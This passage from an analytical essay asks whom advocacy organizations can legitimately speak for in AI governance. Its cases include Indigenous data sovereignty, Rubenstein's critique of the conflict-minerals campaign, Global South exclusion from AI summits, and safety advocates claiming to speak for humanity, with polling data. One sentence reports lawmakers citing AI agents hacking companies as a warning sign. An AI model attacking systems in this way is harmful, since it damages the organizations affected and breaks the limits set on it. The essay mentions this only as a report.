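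The statement also calls First Nations "rights-holders". Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, describes an article in which two United Nations University researchers use the same term. A rights-holder can claim that others need its permission, which is more than the hearing a stakeholder can expect. Canada's reply falls well short of acknowledging a need for permission. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada reports that it received more than 11,000 submissions and "heard from" First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders.

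Indigenous people describe data differently. The Canadian principles begin with ownership, while the Māori technologist Amber Craig, according to Hill (2026) in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, sees information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. The two views may have similar results in practice, since both would keep control with the community. But Craig was giving a workshop, not speaking as a delegate, and a company that quoted her as "the Indigenous view" would be making her a representative without her consent.

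Some demands are about the data centers that AI runs on rather than the models themselves. Gabay (2026), in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*, describes Indigenous leaders' worries about the land, energy and water these centers need. A consultation about a chatbot's refusals would not cover those worries, even if the chatbot ran in a data center next to their reservation.

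### Members who are better off than other members

The case for member-run organizations is weaker when members differ greatly from each other. *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power* describes political scientist Dara Strolovitch's 2000 survey of 286 national organizations that spoke for women, people of color and low-income people in the United States. Strolovitch also interviewed officers at 40 of them. Each organization rated its activity from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active) on four policy issues that affected different people.

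| Type of issue | Example for women's organizations |
|---|---|
| Affects almost everyone | Social Security |
| Affects the organization's constituents about equally | Violence against women |
| Affects a better-off minority of them | Affirmative action in higher education |
| Affects a disadvantaged subgroup | Welfare reform |

A large majority of organizations were significantly less active on the disadvantaged subgroup's issue than on the better-off subgroup's, even when the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people. The organizations that campaigned against poverty did no better. Only 8 of the 66 had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, which matters a great deal to low-income women, and their average score was 1.16. One director said the organization just signed on to "other people's stuff" on such issues.

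The officers weren't hostile to these members, but they often assumed that another organization would deal with the problem, or that gains for some members would eventually help the rest. In *Who gets to judge?*, Nuske (2020) notes that Montanaro uses the finding as an example of skewed representation.

The survey is old, the officers rated their own organizations, and asking about other issues might have given somewhat different results. It also didn't compare member-run organizations with those run by outsiders, so it gives no reason to think outsiders would do better. But it is good evidence that sharing one disadvantage doesn't make people attend to the other disadvantages some of them face.

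This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a bank plans to replace its telephone line with an AI agent and asks an association of blind people for advice. The most active members have office jobs and want the agent to work with their screen readers. Many older blind people don't use computers and want the bank to keep the telephone line. The association could meet all the committee's criteria and still advise the bank only about screen readers.

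CERMI did ask for public services to keep human staff and non-digital channels, which would help people who can't use an agent. But a request like this takes little effort to make, and Strolovitch found that organizations' work for their disadvantaged members tended to be more symbolic and less vigorous. The bank could ask the association how much time it spent on each demand and which one it would give up last.

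According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, some organizations try to correct the bias by adopting rules that move disadvantaged members' issues up the agenda, recruiting leaders from among those members and building ties with local groups that know them better.

### People who can't run an organization

Fewer people need others to speak for them than outsiders tend to assume. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that people with intellectual disabilities can run self-advocacy organizations with enough support, sometimes a lot of it. It suggests asking disabled children for their views at meetings or in essays. Families can have organizations too, but these organizations' role is to help relatives speak for themselves and take control of their own lives.

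Two-year-olds and people with very advanced dementia cannot give an opinion about chatbots, even with support. Anyone who speaks for them is a surrogate, including the charities that negotiate child-safety commitments with AI companies. The difficulty is choosing between surrogates who disagree.

This has already happened with autism. During the committee's public consultation on its general comment, one organization complained that no autistic people had helped draft the text and that parts of it, such as those on early intervention, went against autistic people's interests (UN Geneva, 2018).

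Suppose a company develops a talking toy that rewards autistic four-year-olds for making eye contact. A parents' group welcomes it. An organization of autistic adults says that similar training taught its members to hide their distress. The committee's criteria favor the adults, who at least know what it's like to be an autistic child. But some of these children may never speak or live alone, and adults who can run an organization may know little about their needs. The parents know their own children well, but they would also benefit from a child who is easier to look after.

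Neither group can consent for all these children, so the company should treat what both say as evidence. It can also record how children react to a prototype, show both groups the recordings, and agree in advance which signs of distress would end the project. If the groups still disagree, the company has a good reason to choose the option that is easier to reverse, since a child can start using the toy at six but can't undo two years of training.

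Unlike young children, people with dementia could once say what they wanted. People in the early stages can also run an organization and advise on products for people in the later stages. But their advice may not match how they later feel. For example, a woman might write at 70 that no chatbot should ever imitate her dead husband, but at 78 be calm only when one does. An organization of people with early dementia would probably defend what she wrote, while her daughter might well want to leave the chatbot on.

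## Organizations in rich countries speaking for people in poorer ones

Miners in eastern Congo and data labelers in Nairobi can speak for themselves, unlike someone with advanced dementia, but they live thousands of miles from the officials who make the decisions, so an organization in Washington or London often speaks for them. Its staff know the officials, can afford the travel and write good English. If the staff are wrong, the people they speak for live with the consequences.

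### The conflict-minerals law

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that President Obama signed in July 2010, required companies to show that the minerals in their products didn't come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or, if they did, that they hadn't contributed to the war there. Two Western organizations, the Enough Project in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, led the campaign for the section and helped write it. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2014) uses the case to rethink what such organizations owe the people they campaign for.

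Before the act passed, academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would find the rules too costly and move elsewhere, leaving tens of thousands of Congolese miners without work. They also thought that the minerals trade played only a small part in the war, so regulating it wouldn't bring peace. Rubenstein judges that they were largely right. Congolese civil-society organizations estimated that the section had seriously hurt 5 to 12 million people, including miners' dependents, though a range that wide can only be a rough guess.

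In October 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to write the law's detailed rules, held a public roundtable. Rubenstein says the two organizations helped shape the speaker list. She relies on Laura Seay, a critic of the law, who wrote that members of Congress had let Enough choose most of the witnesses at hearings on it, so that few dissenters were heard. Enough replied that it "wasn't involved with this event", although several of its staff attended.

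Enough also disputed the critics' account of the law's effects, but its 2012 report was only somewhat positive. Global Witness could cite its research, including a survey of residents in seven mining communities, which it published two years after the law passed. Rubenstein accepts that nobody can settle the dispute for certain. She gives the critics more weight because both organizations had financial and institutional reasons to keep believing that minerals drove the war.

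### "We never claimed to represent them"

The two organizations did badly as representatives of the miners, because the miners hadn't authorized them and couldn't punish them. But Rubenstein imagines the organizations replying that they never claimed to represent anyone and were only giving an expert opinion on an American law.

Most organizations of this kind do not claim to speak for people in poorer countries. In one survey that Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% of the organizations claimed to speak for the South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 2012 she searched the websites of 15 of the largest humanitarian and development organizations and found none that claimed to represent poor and marginalized people.

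She thinks the reply is hard to refute because people disagree about what counts as representing. If organizations decide for themselves, any of them can escape criticism by denying that it represents anyone. If the audience decides, as Salkin holds, organizations get no say in the standard that others apply to them. A third option is to look at whether the organization made claims to others about a group's interests. This is certainly true of Enough, but it could describe the same activity as taking part in a public debate. Advocates also do a lot that isn't representation by any definition, such as introducing a local group to officials.

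So Rubenstein would ask whether the organization misused its power. An organization that can shape a law has what she calls quasi-governmental power, whether or not it speaks for anybody. She proposes four principles, roughly in order of importance:

1. Don't seriously damage the basic interests of any poor or marginalized person, and support only policies that should do such groups more good than harm.
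2. Displace vulnerable groups and their more legitimate representatives as little as possible.
3. Keep to a minimum your capacity to interfere in these groups' lives without having to take their views into account.
4. Be wary of "lowball" offers, which a partner accepts only because past or present injustice has left it with nothing better.

The principle about displacement best explains what went wrong. Even if Section 1502 had turned out well for the miners, Enough and Global Witness would still have helped fill the places from which Congolese critics could have challenged them. Displacement can lead to bad laws, and Congolese leaders had foreseen many of this law's problems. It also stops local groups from gaining experience. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil-society leader, admitted that organizations in eastern Congo had "problems", but they could have learned from taking part. Rubenstein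 also thinks it matters in itself that people help shape what happens to them.

The principle about interference applies even to an organization that does nothing. If Enough had declined an invitation to help write the law, Congress could still have asked it again, and Congolese groups would have had reason to stay on good terms with it. Kajemba said they were "not very happy" with the two organizations but were ready to work with them because they were so influential.

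Rubenstein contrasts this with Oxfam's work in Ghana. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organizations published a report arguing that the share of Ghanaians covered by the national health insurance scheme, officially about 62%, might be as low as 18%. The insurance authority accused Oxfam of trying to tarnish an African initiative, but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower figure. The World Bank kept calling the document "the Oxfam report", which annoyed the Ghanaian partners. Oxfam may have displaced them without meaning to, but it couldn't dictate policy, because Ghanaian officials and organizations were well placed to argue back, whereas the Congolese critics had no such standing in Washington.

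### What a defender of the representation test would answer

The best reply is that Rubenstein's principles depend on representation, the idea she wants to set aside. An organization can't make way for "more legitimate" representatives without a theory of representation to identify them. A congressional aide who decides to invite Kajemba instead of Enough should still ask which miners Kajemba has talked to and whether they agree with him.

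A defender could also reject the denial. On Salkin's account, if Congress treats an organization's testimony as the miners' own view, the organization represents them and owes them consultation, even if it denies this on its website. The same is true when the testimony is also a contribution to a debate.

However, Rubenstein's test covers a case that the representation test does not. An organization can take the last speaking slot, talk only about technical matters, make no claims about anyone, and still keep out the one person who would have objected. It seems sensible to use her test to decide whether an organization should take a seat, and the representation test to decide who should have it instead.

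A case like Section 1502 could easily arise in AI. Suppose a campaign group in Washington drafts a law requiring AI companies to show that no exploited workers labeled their training data. The cheapest way to comply might be to move the work out of Kenya. The labelers there would lose their jobs, as many of Sama's workers did when Meta ended its contract. The labelers might still want the law, or they might want it to make companies stay and improve conditions. Kenya's Data Labelers Association could find out which they prefer, but only if someone asked it before the drafting was finished.

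Under Rubenstein's principles, the Washington group should offer its place at the hearing to the association and perhaps lend it a lawyer. The group should be wary of offering to pay the association's fare to Washington in return for its signature on a finished draft, since the association might well accept only because it couldn't otherwise afford to go. Rubenstein suggests that a fairer offer would give the partner a say based on its expertise or the size of the group it represents, rather than on how much it can pay.

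### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held a series of international AI summits since 2023. The first, at Bletchley Park in England that November, had about 100 attendees. Matt Clifford, one of the planners, said the venue was small and the organizers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 bodies under "academia and civil society". Only six are based outside Europe and North America, and two of those are in wealthy Singapore and Abu Dhabi. The only African one is the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments created, so the category includes no independent African organization. Three African governments also attended the summit.

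More than 100 organizations signed an open letter complaining that the UK government's AI summit excluded the workers and communities AI affects most, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Three British organizations coordinated the letter, but the signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation. The confederation has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, so the complaint had some mandate from outside Britain.

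At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. All ten countries were rich. Poorer countries' governments participated less than they had at Bletchley. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia attended Bletchley but are missing from the list of governments in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes only one African country, Rwanda.

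Before the Paris summit of February 2025, campaigners published a letter asking for open selection of civil-society participants, a duty to respond to their contributions, and funding. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* reproduces the letter with 43 signatories. Only two signed for organizations based in the Global South, Data Privacy Brasil itself and Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative, so the demand for inclusion came almost entirely from rich countries.

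New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credits the Indian government with real improvements: it set up working groups, put civil-society sessions on the main program and opened the event to the public. But it excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. The paper calls the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which organizers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions. The four writers work for organizations that want more influence at these summits and that ran their own event in Delhi, so they have reason to stress the shortcomings, though anyone could check whether civil society was excluded that day.

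### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but the United States stayed away or remained at the margins.

The totals for everyone else conflict. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 stakeholder organizations. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports figures from a first-day press briefing of more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 entities. Neither set of totals shows which regions people came from, who spoke, or whose travel the organizers paid for.

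The roughly 1,500 written submissions are better documented. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. This is a big change from Bletchley. But about three-quarters of the world's people live in Asia and Africa, so those continents may still have been underrepresented. A written submission also costs far less than a trip to Geneva.

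A separate event with a similar name, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in July 2025, did publish a regional figure. The host said 76% of the more than 9,000 participants came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). But people can attend a summit without being present for the important conversations, as happened in New Delhi.

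The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint assessment of the Geneva meeting by five civil-society coalitions, found too few women and Indigenous people represented and too little direct contact between governments and other participants. It also asked the UN to help participants from the South get visas and to make sure that civil society gets a fair share of the speaking roles given to developing countries. Without that share, organizers could achieve regional balance by giving every African slot to a minister.

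The imbalance among governments used to be much worse. A UN advisory body counted the countries that had joined none of seven international AI initiatives from 2019 to 2024, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
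| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

*Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) reproduces this count and adds a June 2025 survey by Globethics, an ethics organization based in Geneva. The 85 organizations that responded, from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, rated how well AI governance represented their region's interests at 2.76 out of 5. Those that had taken part in AI governance processes in the previous three years rated their own influence at 3.2. When asked what held them back, 60% named a lack of money, 49% a lack of technical expertise and 42% too few staff. Only eight had taken part in international negotiations, and 42 had worked on AI through academic collaborations.

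Only about half of the survey's 85 respondents had taken part in AI governance, so the influence score is based on roughly 43 answers. Globethics recruited through its own network and mostly in English. Nearly half of the organizations had more than 50 staff, and some were universities. Small village groups would probably have given lower scores, but the survey can't show this.

### What Southern organizations asked for

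The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says that a successful Dialogue would agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. The alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) also asks for worker protections and funding for Southern countries to take part in AI governance and audit AI systems in their own regions.

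The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) goes further and calls for governments to adopt the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, familiar from climate negotiations, every country has duties, but those that did more to cause a problem do more to fix it. The forum argues that the South has borne most of the long-term damage from extraction in the digital economy and that international rules should redress this. The Paris letter made no similar demand. It was about procedure, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a group in Paris or London has less reason to think of asking its own government to pay.

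In October 2026, 80 organizations and individuals endorsed an open letter from MAP-AI, a project that promotes wider participation in AI governance. They want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and to make those rules openly, however urgent the risks seem. They welcome the warnings of AI company leaders and employees, but say these shouldn't draw attention away from harms that others have documented for years, such as the exploitation of data workers. They prefer several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator.

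The letter comes only partly from the global South, because MAP-AI is a joint project of the Centre for Communication Governance at a Delhi law university and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies. The letter recommends that leading AI companies adopt the Global Network Initiative's own principles. Those principles may be good, but the recommendation comes partly from the organization behind them. According to the Centre, MAP-AI consulted widely for its earlier submission to the UN, holding meetings on four continents.

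People and organizations in the Global South also disagree with each other. According to its summary, the Geneva meeting included calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and ask which companies profit from it. They also want enforceable duties for AI companies and governments. A company that heard only one of these positions and reported it as "the view of the Global South" would be wrong.

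### The same question in Delhi and Nairobi

Suppose India's agriculture ministry consults a policy institute in Delhi about rules for a chatbot that advises farmers on pesticides. The institute is Indian, but its staff are mostly lawyers who work in English. Farmers can't dismiss them, and many farmers have never heard of them.

Rubenstein argues that international organizations are often second-best representatives because they often lack detailed local knowledge, their leaders tend to be from richer countries, and the people affected can't sanction them. All three problems could apply to the institute in a milder form, with class and language taking the place of nationality. Rubenstein suspects that her arguments extend to other kinds of organization but doesn't develop the point. Aneja and Gupta say that hierarchies of power exist within nations as well as between them.

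Statements to the UN also raise the question of whom an organization speaks for. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* draws on consultations with several experts and institutions to describe what AI means for "the African people". Those consultations are a sound basis for expert advice, but they don't show what African people in general want. The Association for Progressive Communications has a clearer mandate for *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), since it has 73 member organizations and, with its individual associates, is active in more than 60 countries. A company would still have to ask whom those members are accountable to.

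None of this justifies inviting a London organization instead of the one in Delhi. The Delhi institute knows Indian law, and farmers can more easily reach it, embarrass it in the local press or complain about it to a government they elect. Officials can also use the question "whom do you represent?" to dismiss critics, much as Ghana's insurance authority did when it treated a report by three Ghanaian organizations as Oxfam's. The ministry could ask the institute about the law and ask farmers' unions, in their own languages, what farmers want from the chatbot.

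Farmers' unions can have the same problem. If landowners run one, it may ignore the hired laborers who spray the pesticide, and the laborers might prefer help from a foreign organization. Rubenstein thinks a foreign organization that can't agree with a group about the group's interests should usually work elsewhere. She acknowledges that the choice is harder when an especially oppressed minority wants the outsider's help and the majority doesn't.

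## Speaking for humanity and for future generations

People who campaign about the dangers of advanced AI often speak for all of humanity, and sometimes for people who won't be born for centuries and so can't object. These AI safety advocates include researchers, non-profits and employees of the AI companies. They think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they want companies or governments to act before that happens.

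### What the letters say

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", according to the copy on Longterm Wiki.

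That May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* quotes the full sentence.

In a new statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He said the institute had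 asked, and that people "think it's unacceptable".

The best-known letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, makes a narrower request. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter begins with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, the lawmakers who led the work on three state AI safety laws gave a similar warning in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all".

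People who write and promote such letters may be warning humanity of a danger, saying what humanity wants, or claiming to act for people not yet born, who can't speak for themselves. The 2023 sentence on extinction only warns of danger. Aguirre made the second claim, which is about public opinion. Letter writers seldom state the third outright, but they imply it whenever they talk about extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the point openly in a 2022 book on what we owe the future, comparing future people to a disenfranchised group because they can't vote, lobby or run for office.

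### An argument in four steps

Together, the claims suggest an argument for giving safety advocates a seat wherever someone makes decisions about advanced AI:

1. Advanced AI will affect everyone, including people not yet born.
2. Everyone a decision affects deserves a voice in it.
3. People who can't speak for themselves need someone to speak for them.
4. Safety advocates track the interests of all these people.

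The first premise is very plausible if the companies build anything like what they say they are building. But it doesn't follow that everyone has the same interest. A cancer patient who hopes that AI will find a drug in time could die because of a ten-year pause, while an illustrator might keep their career because of it.

The second premise is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Its breadth is less of a problem in the case of advanced AI, since nearly everyone has a lot at stake. But the principle entitles the people affected to a voice, and an advocate is entitled to one only on their behalf.

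The third premise applies to infants and the unborn, but most living people can answer questions, so anyone who speaks for living people needs evidence of what they think. No such evidence exists for people who will live in 2200. The fourth premise is the weakest and has to be tested separately for living and future people.

### What the polls found

Aguirre's claim to have asked humanity rests on a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" which said that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". When asked how companies should develop it, 30% said they never should, and about 34% said they should do so only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The institute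 reported the combined figure of 64%.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used a much higher number, saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Tegmark seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. If so, the 95% includes about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, the 16% whom the pollsters called ambiguous, and about 4% who fell into none of the pollsters' groups. Unlike the 95%, the 64% is a fair summary of the poll.

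Other pollsters have found majorities for caution. Three of the main polls from 2026 are AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams reports that a fourth, by Data for Progress, tested a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

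| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once it is safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or another policy, such as a ban? | Standards win every time |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Do you support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence? | More than two-thirds yes |
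| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options is best for US companies? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

More than two-thirds of voters support a ban when a pollster asks about it alone, but a ban loses to mandatory standards when voters have to choose. These answers are consistent, because a voter can prefer a ban to doing nothing and prefer standards to a ban. Support for stopping development also depends on how the question is asked. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, but respondents could support several approaches, and 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development. When Quinnipiac asked people to pick a single option a year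 later, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not end it.

Advocates of a ban and advocates of ordinary regulation can each cite a poll in which a majority agrees with them. Nearly all the polls support the weaker claim that most Americans want AI companies to be more careful than they are.

The polls also show what people worry about most. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Many safety organizations concentrate on AI that escapes human control. If one of them told a government that the public fears rogue AI, it would be right, but it would omit the more common concern about human misuse.

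Another problem is that voters don't seem to be demanding action as urgently as advocates are. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Perhaps voters say "likely" to a pollster without quite believing it, or believe it but think they can't do anything about it.

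Opinion outside the United States is more mixed. A survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which puts it ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes surveys in 30 countries, and in many of them the share of people who said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. Those questions were about AI products and services, and a person can like a translation app and still oppose superintelligence. Still, the results are a reason not to report an American poll as the opinion of humanity.

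### Why agreement doesn't choose a speaker

Even a perfect poll would show only that people agree with a position, not that they had chosen anyone to speak for them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters polled in December 2025 favored a careful approach to AI, but they split over whether the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. Similarly, AP-NORC found that 39% trust neither American party to handle AI well.

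The Bryson Gillette respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to determine how advanced AI develops, with technology companies fourth. The sources they trusted for guidance on safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, while one in five trusted nobody. This is decent evidence that the public would like officials to listen to people such as the safety advocates. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results "a clear mandate" for policymakers and industry leaders to be cautious, which is reasonable as long as nobody thinks the mandate belongs to the institute.

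The difference matters in practice as soon as someone offers a deal. If a government offered to require independent testing of every large model in return for dropping the demand for a ban, some of the 64% would accept immediately and others would be furious, so the institute couldn't use the poll to decide which answer to give.

Signatures are better in one respect, because signatories choose to endorse a particular text. The 2025 statement had more than 50,000 of them, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, which is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to one political camp. But 50,000 people are about six in every million worldwide, and they selected themselves. The count may also be slightly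 unreliable. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) wondered whether it included names from a petition site that checks signatures less carefully, though nobody there confirmed it.

A signature also gives organizers less authority than they might like. O'Callahan (2026), who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a simple reason for signing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*: "I agree with the statement." That commits O'Callahan to the statement, but not to anything its organizers ask for afterwards.

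The state lawmakers behind the September letter have a mandate only to write laws for their own states, so being elected gives them no added authority when they warn "us all".

Company leaders face the same objection. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Austin correctly replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin then cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards, even at the cost of slower development, and calls this "the will of the people". The result is strong evidence that officials who put speed first disagree with most of the public, but it covers only one question, and a legislature would still have to decide what the standards should require.

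### People who don't exist yet

People in the year 2200 can't join an organization today, read its submission or complain about it. They can't use any of Montanaro's eight ways of holding a representative to account, so anyone who speaks for them is at best a surrogate. The surrogate's work is also unusually hard to check. A researcher could ask some kidney patients whether the nurses were right about them, but can't ask people who haven't been born.

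We can still safely guess that people in 2200 will need food and breathable air, and that they'll probably want to be able to change rules they dislike. Guesses become less reliable as they get more specific. "They wouldn't want us to go extinct" is about as safe as such a claim can be, but "they would want a pause in 2027" depends on forecasts about AI that experts dispute.

It is also unclear who these future people are. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that large policies change who gets born. A ten-year pause in AI would change people's jobs, where they live and whom they meet, so after a few generations the population would consist of different individuals than it would have without the pause. Extinction makes the puzzle worse, because the people the advocates were speaking for would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. Advocates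 can oppose extinction without solving this, since it would also kill everyone alive, but if they rely on that reason they are speaking for people alive today.

Advocates of faster AI development also appeal to the interests of future generations. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and asked what world we are building for our children and their children. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling space loses a huge number of possible lives, but that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

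That second result depends on counting every possible life equally. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about people who will exist whatever we do, would give the cancer patient much more weight and accept only a far shorter delay. The disagreement is about ethics and how likely a disaster is, not about the wishes of future people, which nobody knows.

### Official proxies

Political theorists have suggested several ways to give future people a formal voice. In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed that the environmental movement act as their electorate and choose members of parliament on their behalf. That movement roughly agreed on what it wanted. People disagree more about AI, so someone would first have to decide whether the electorate consisted of people who want a pause or people who share Andreessen's view, and that choice would settle most of the votes in advance.

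Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed in 2009 that a third of a legislature should be able to delay a bill until after the next election, or force a referendum on it, if the bill might seriously harm future people. An advantage is that the people using this power are elected. But delay protects future people only when the status quo is safe. If legislators delayed an AI safety bill, companies could carry on as before until after the election.

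Dennis Thompson's 2010 proposal seems the most useful for AI. Thompson thought we should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that future citizens can govern themselves as much as we can. An advocate who takes this view doesn't have to guess what people in 2200 will want. This view gives a strong reason not to build a system that nobody could shut down, and a weaker reason to be wary of a permanent ban. The 2025 statement fits this view fairly well because it sets conditions for lifting the ban.

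A few countries have created offices to speak for future generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations that could comment on bills and ask for time to examine them. Some members thought it interfered too much, and parliament let it lapse after one commissioner's term. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into its general ombudsman's office a few years later.

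Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a 2015 law that makes public bodies consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations, which the bodies must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh first minister canceled it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. It's hard to say how much Howe's opposition influenced the decision.

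These offices can justify their right to speak better than a campaign group can, because a parliament gave them the job, the law defines their powers, and they report in public. But living people authorized them, and living politicians got rid of two of the three when they became inconvenient or no longer seemed worth the trouble. The Welsh commissioner also has no power over AI companies. A government that wanted a proxy for future people in AI policy could extend the remit of an office like this one, and it would be sensible to have the office publish the arguments for both more and less caution.

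### Does a warning need a mandate?

Safety advocates can reply that most of this misses the point, because a warning should be judged by its reasons. If a hiker tells a village that the dam above it is cracking, the villagers should go and look at the dam. The 2023 sentence on extinction was a warning of this kind, and so was much of *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics who ask who elected the Future of Life Institute, after it complained about "unelected tech leaders", also make a weak point, because the companies are making the decisions and someone without authority can still observe that others lack it.

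I think this reply is correct as far as it goes. It also answers most complaints about motives. O'Callahan describes critics who suspect that signatories want to capture regulators or advertise their own products, and says the signatories he knows are sincere. Sincerity hardly matters for claims that outsiders can test, but it matters more when company employees describe what unreleased models can do, since the rest of us partly have to take their word for it.

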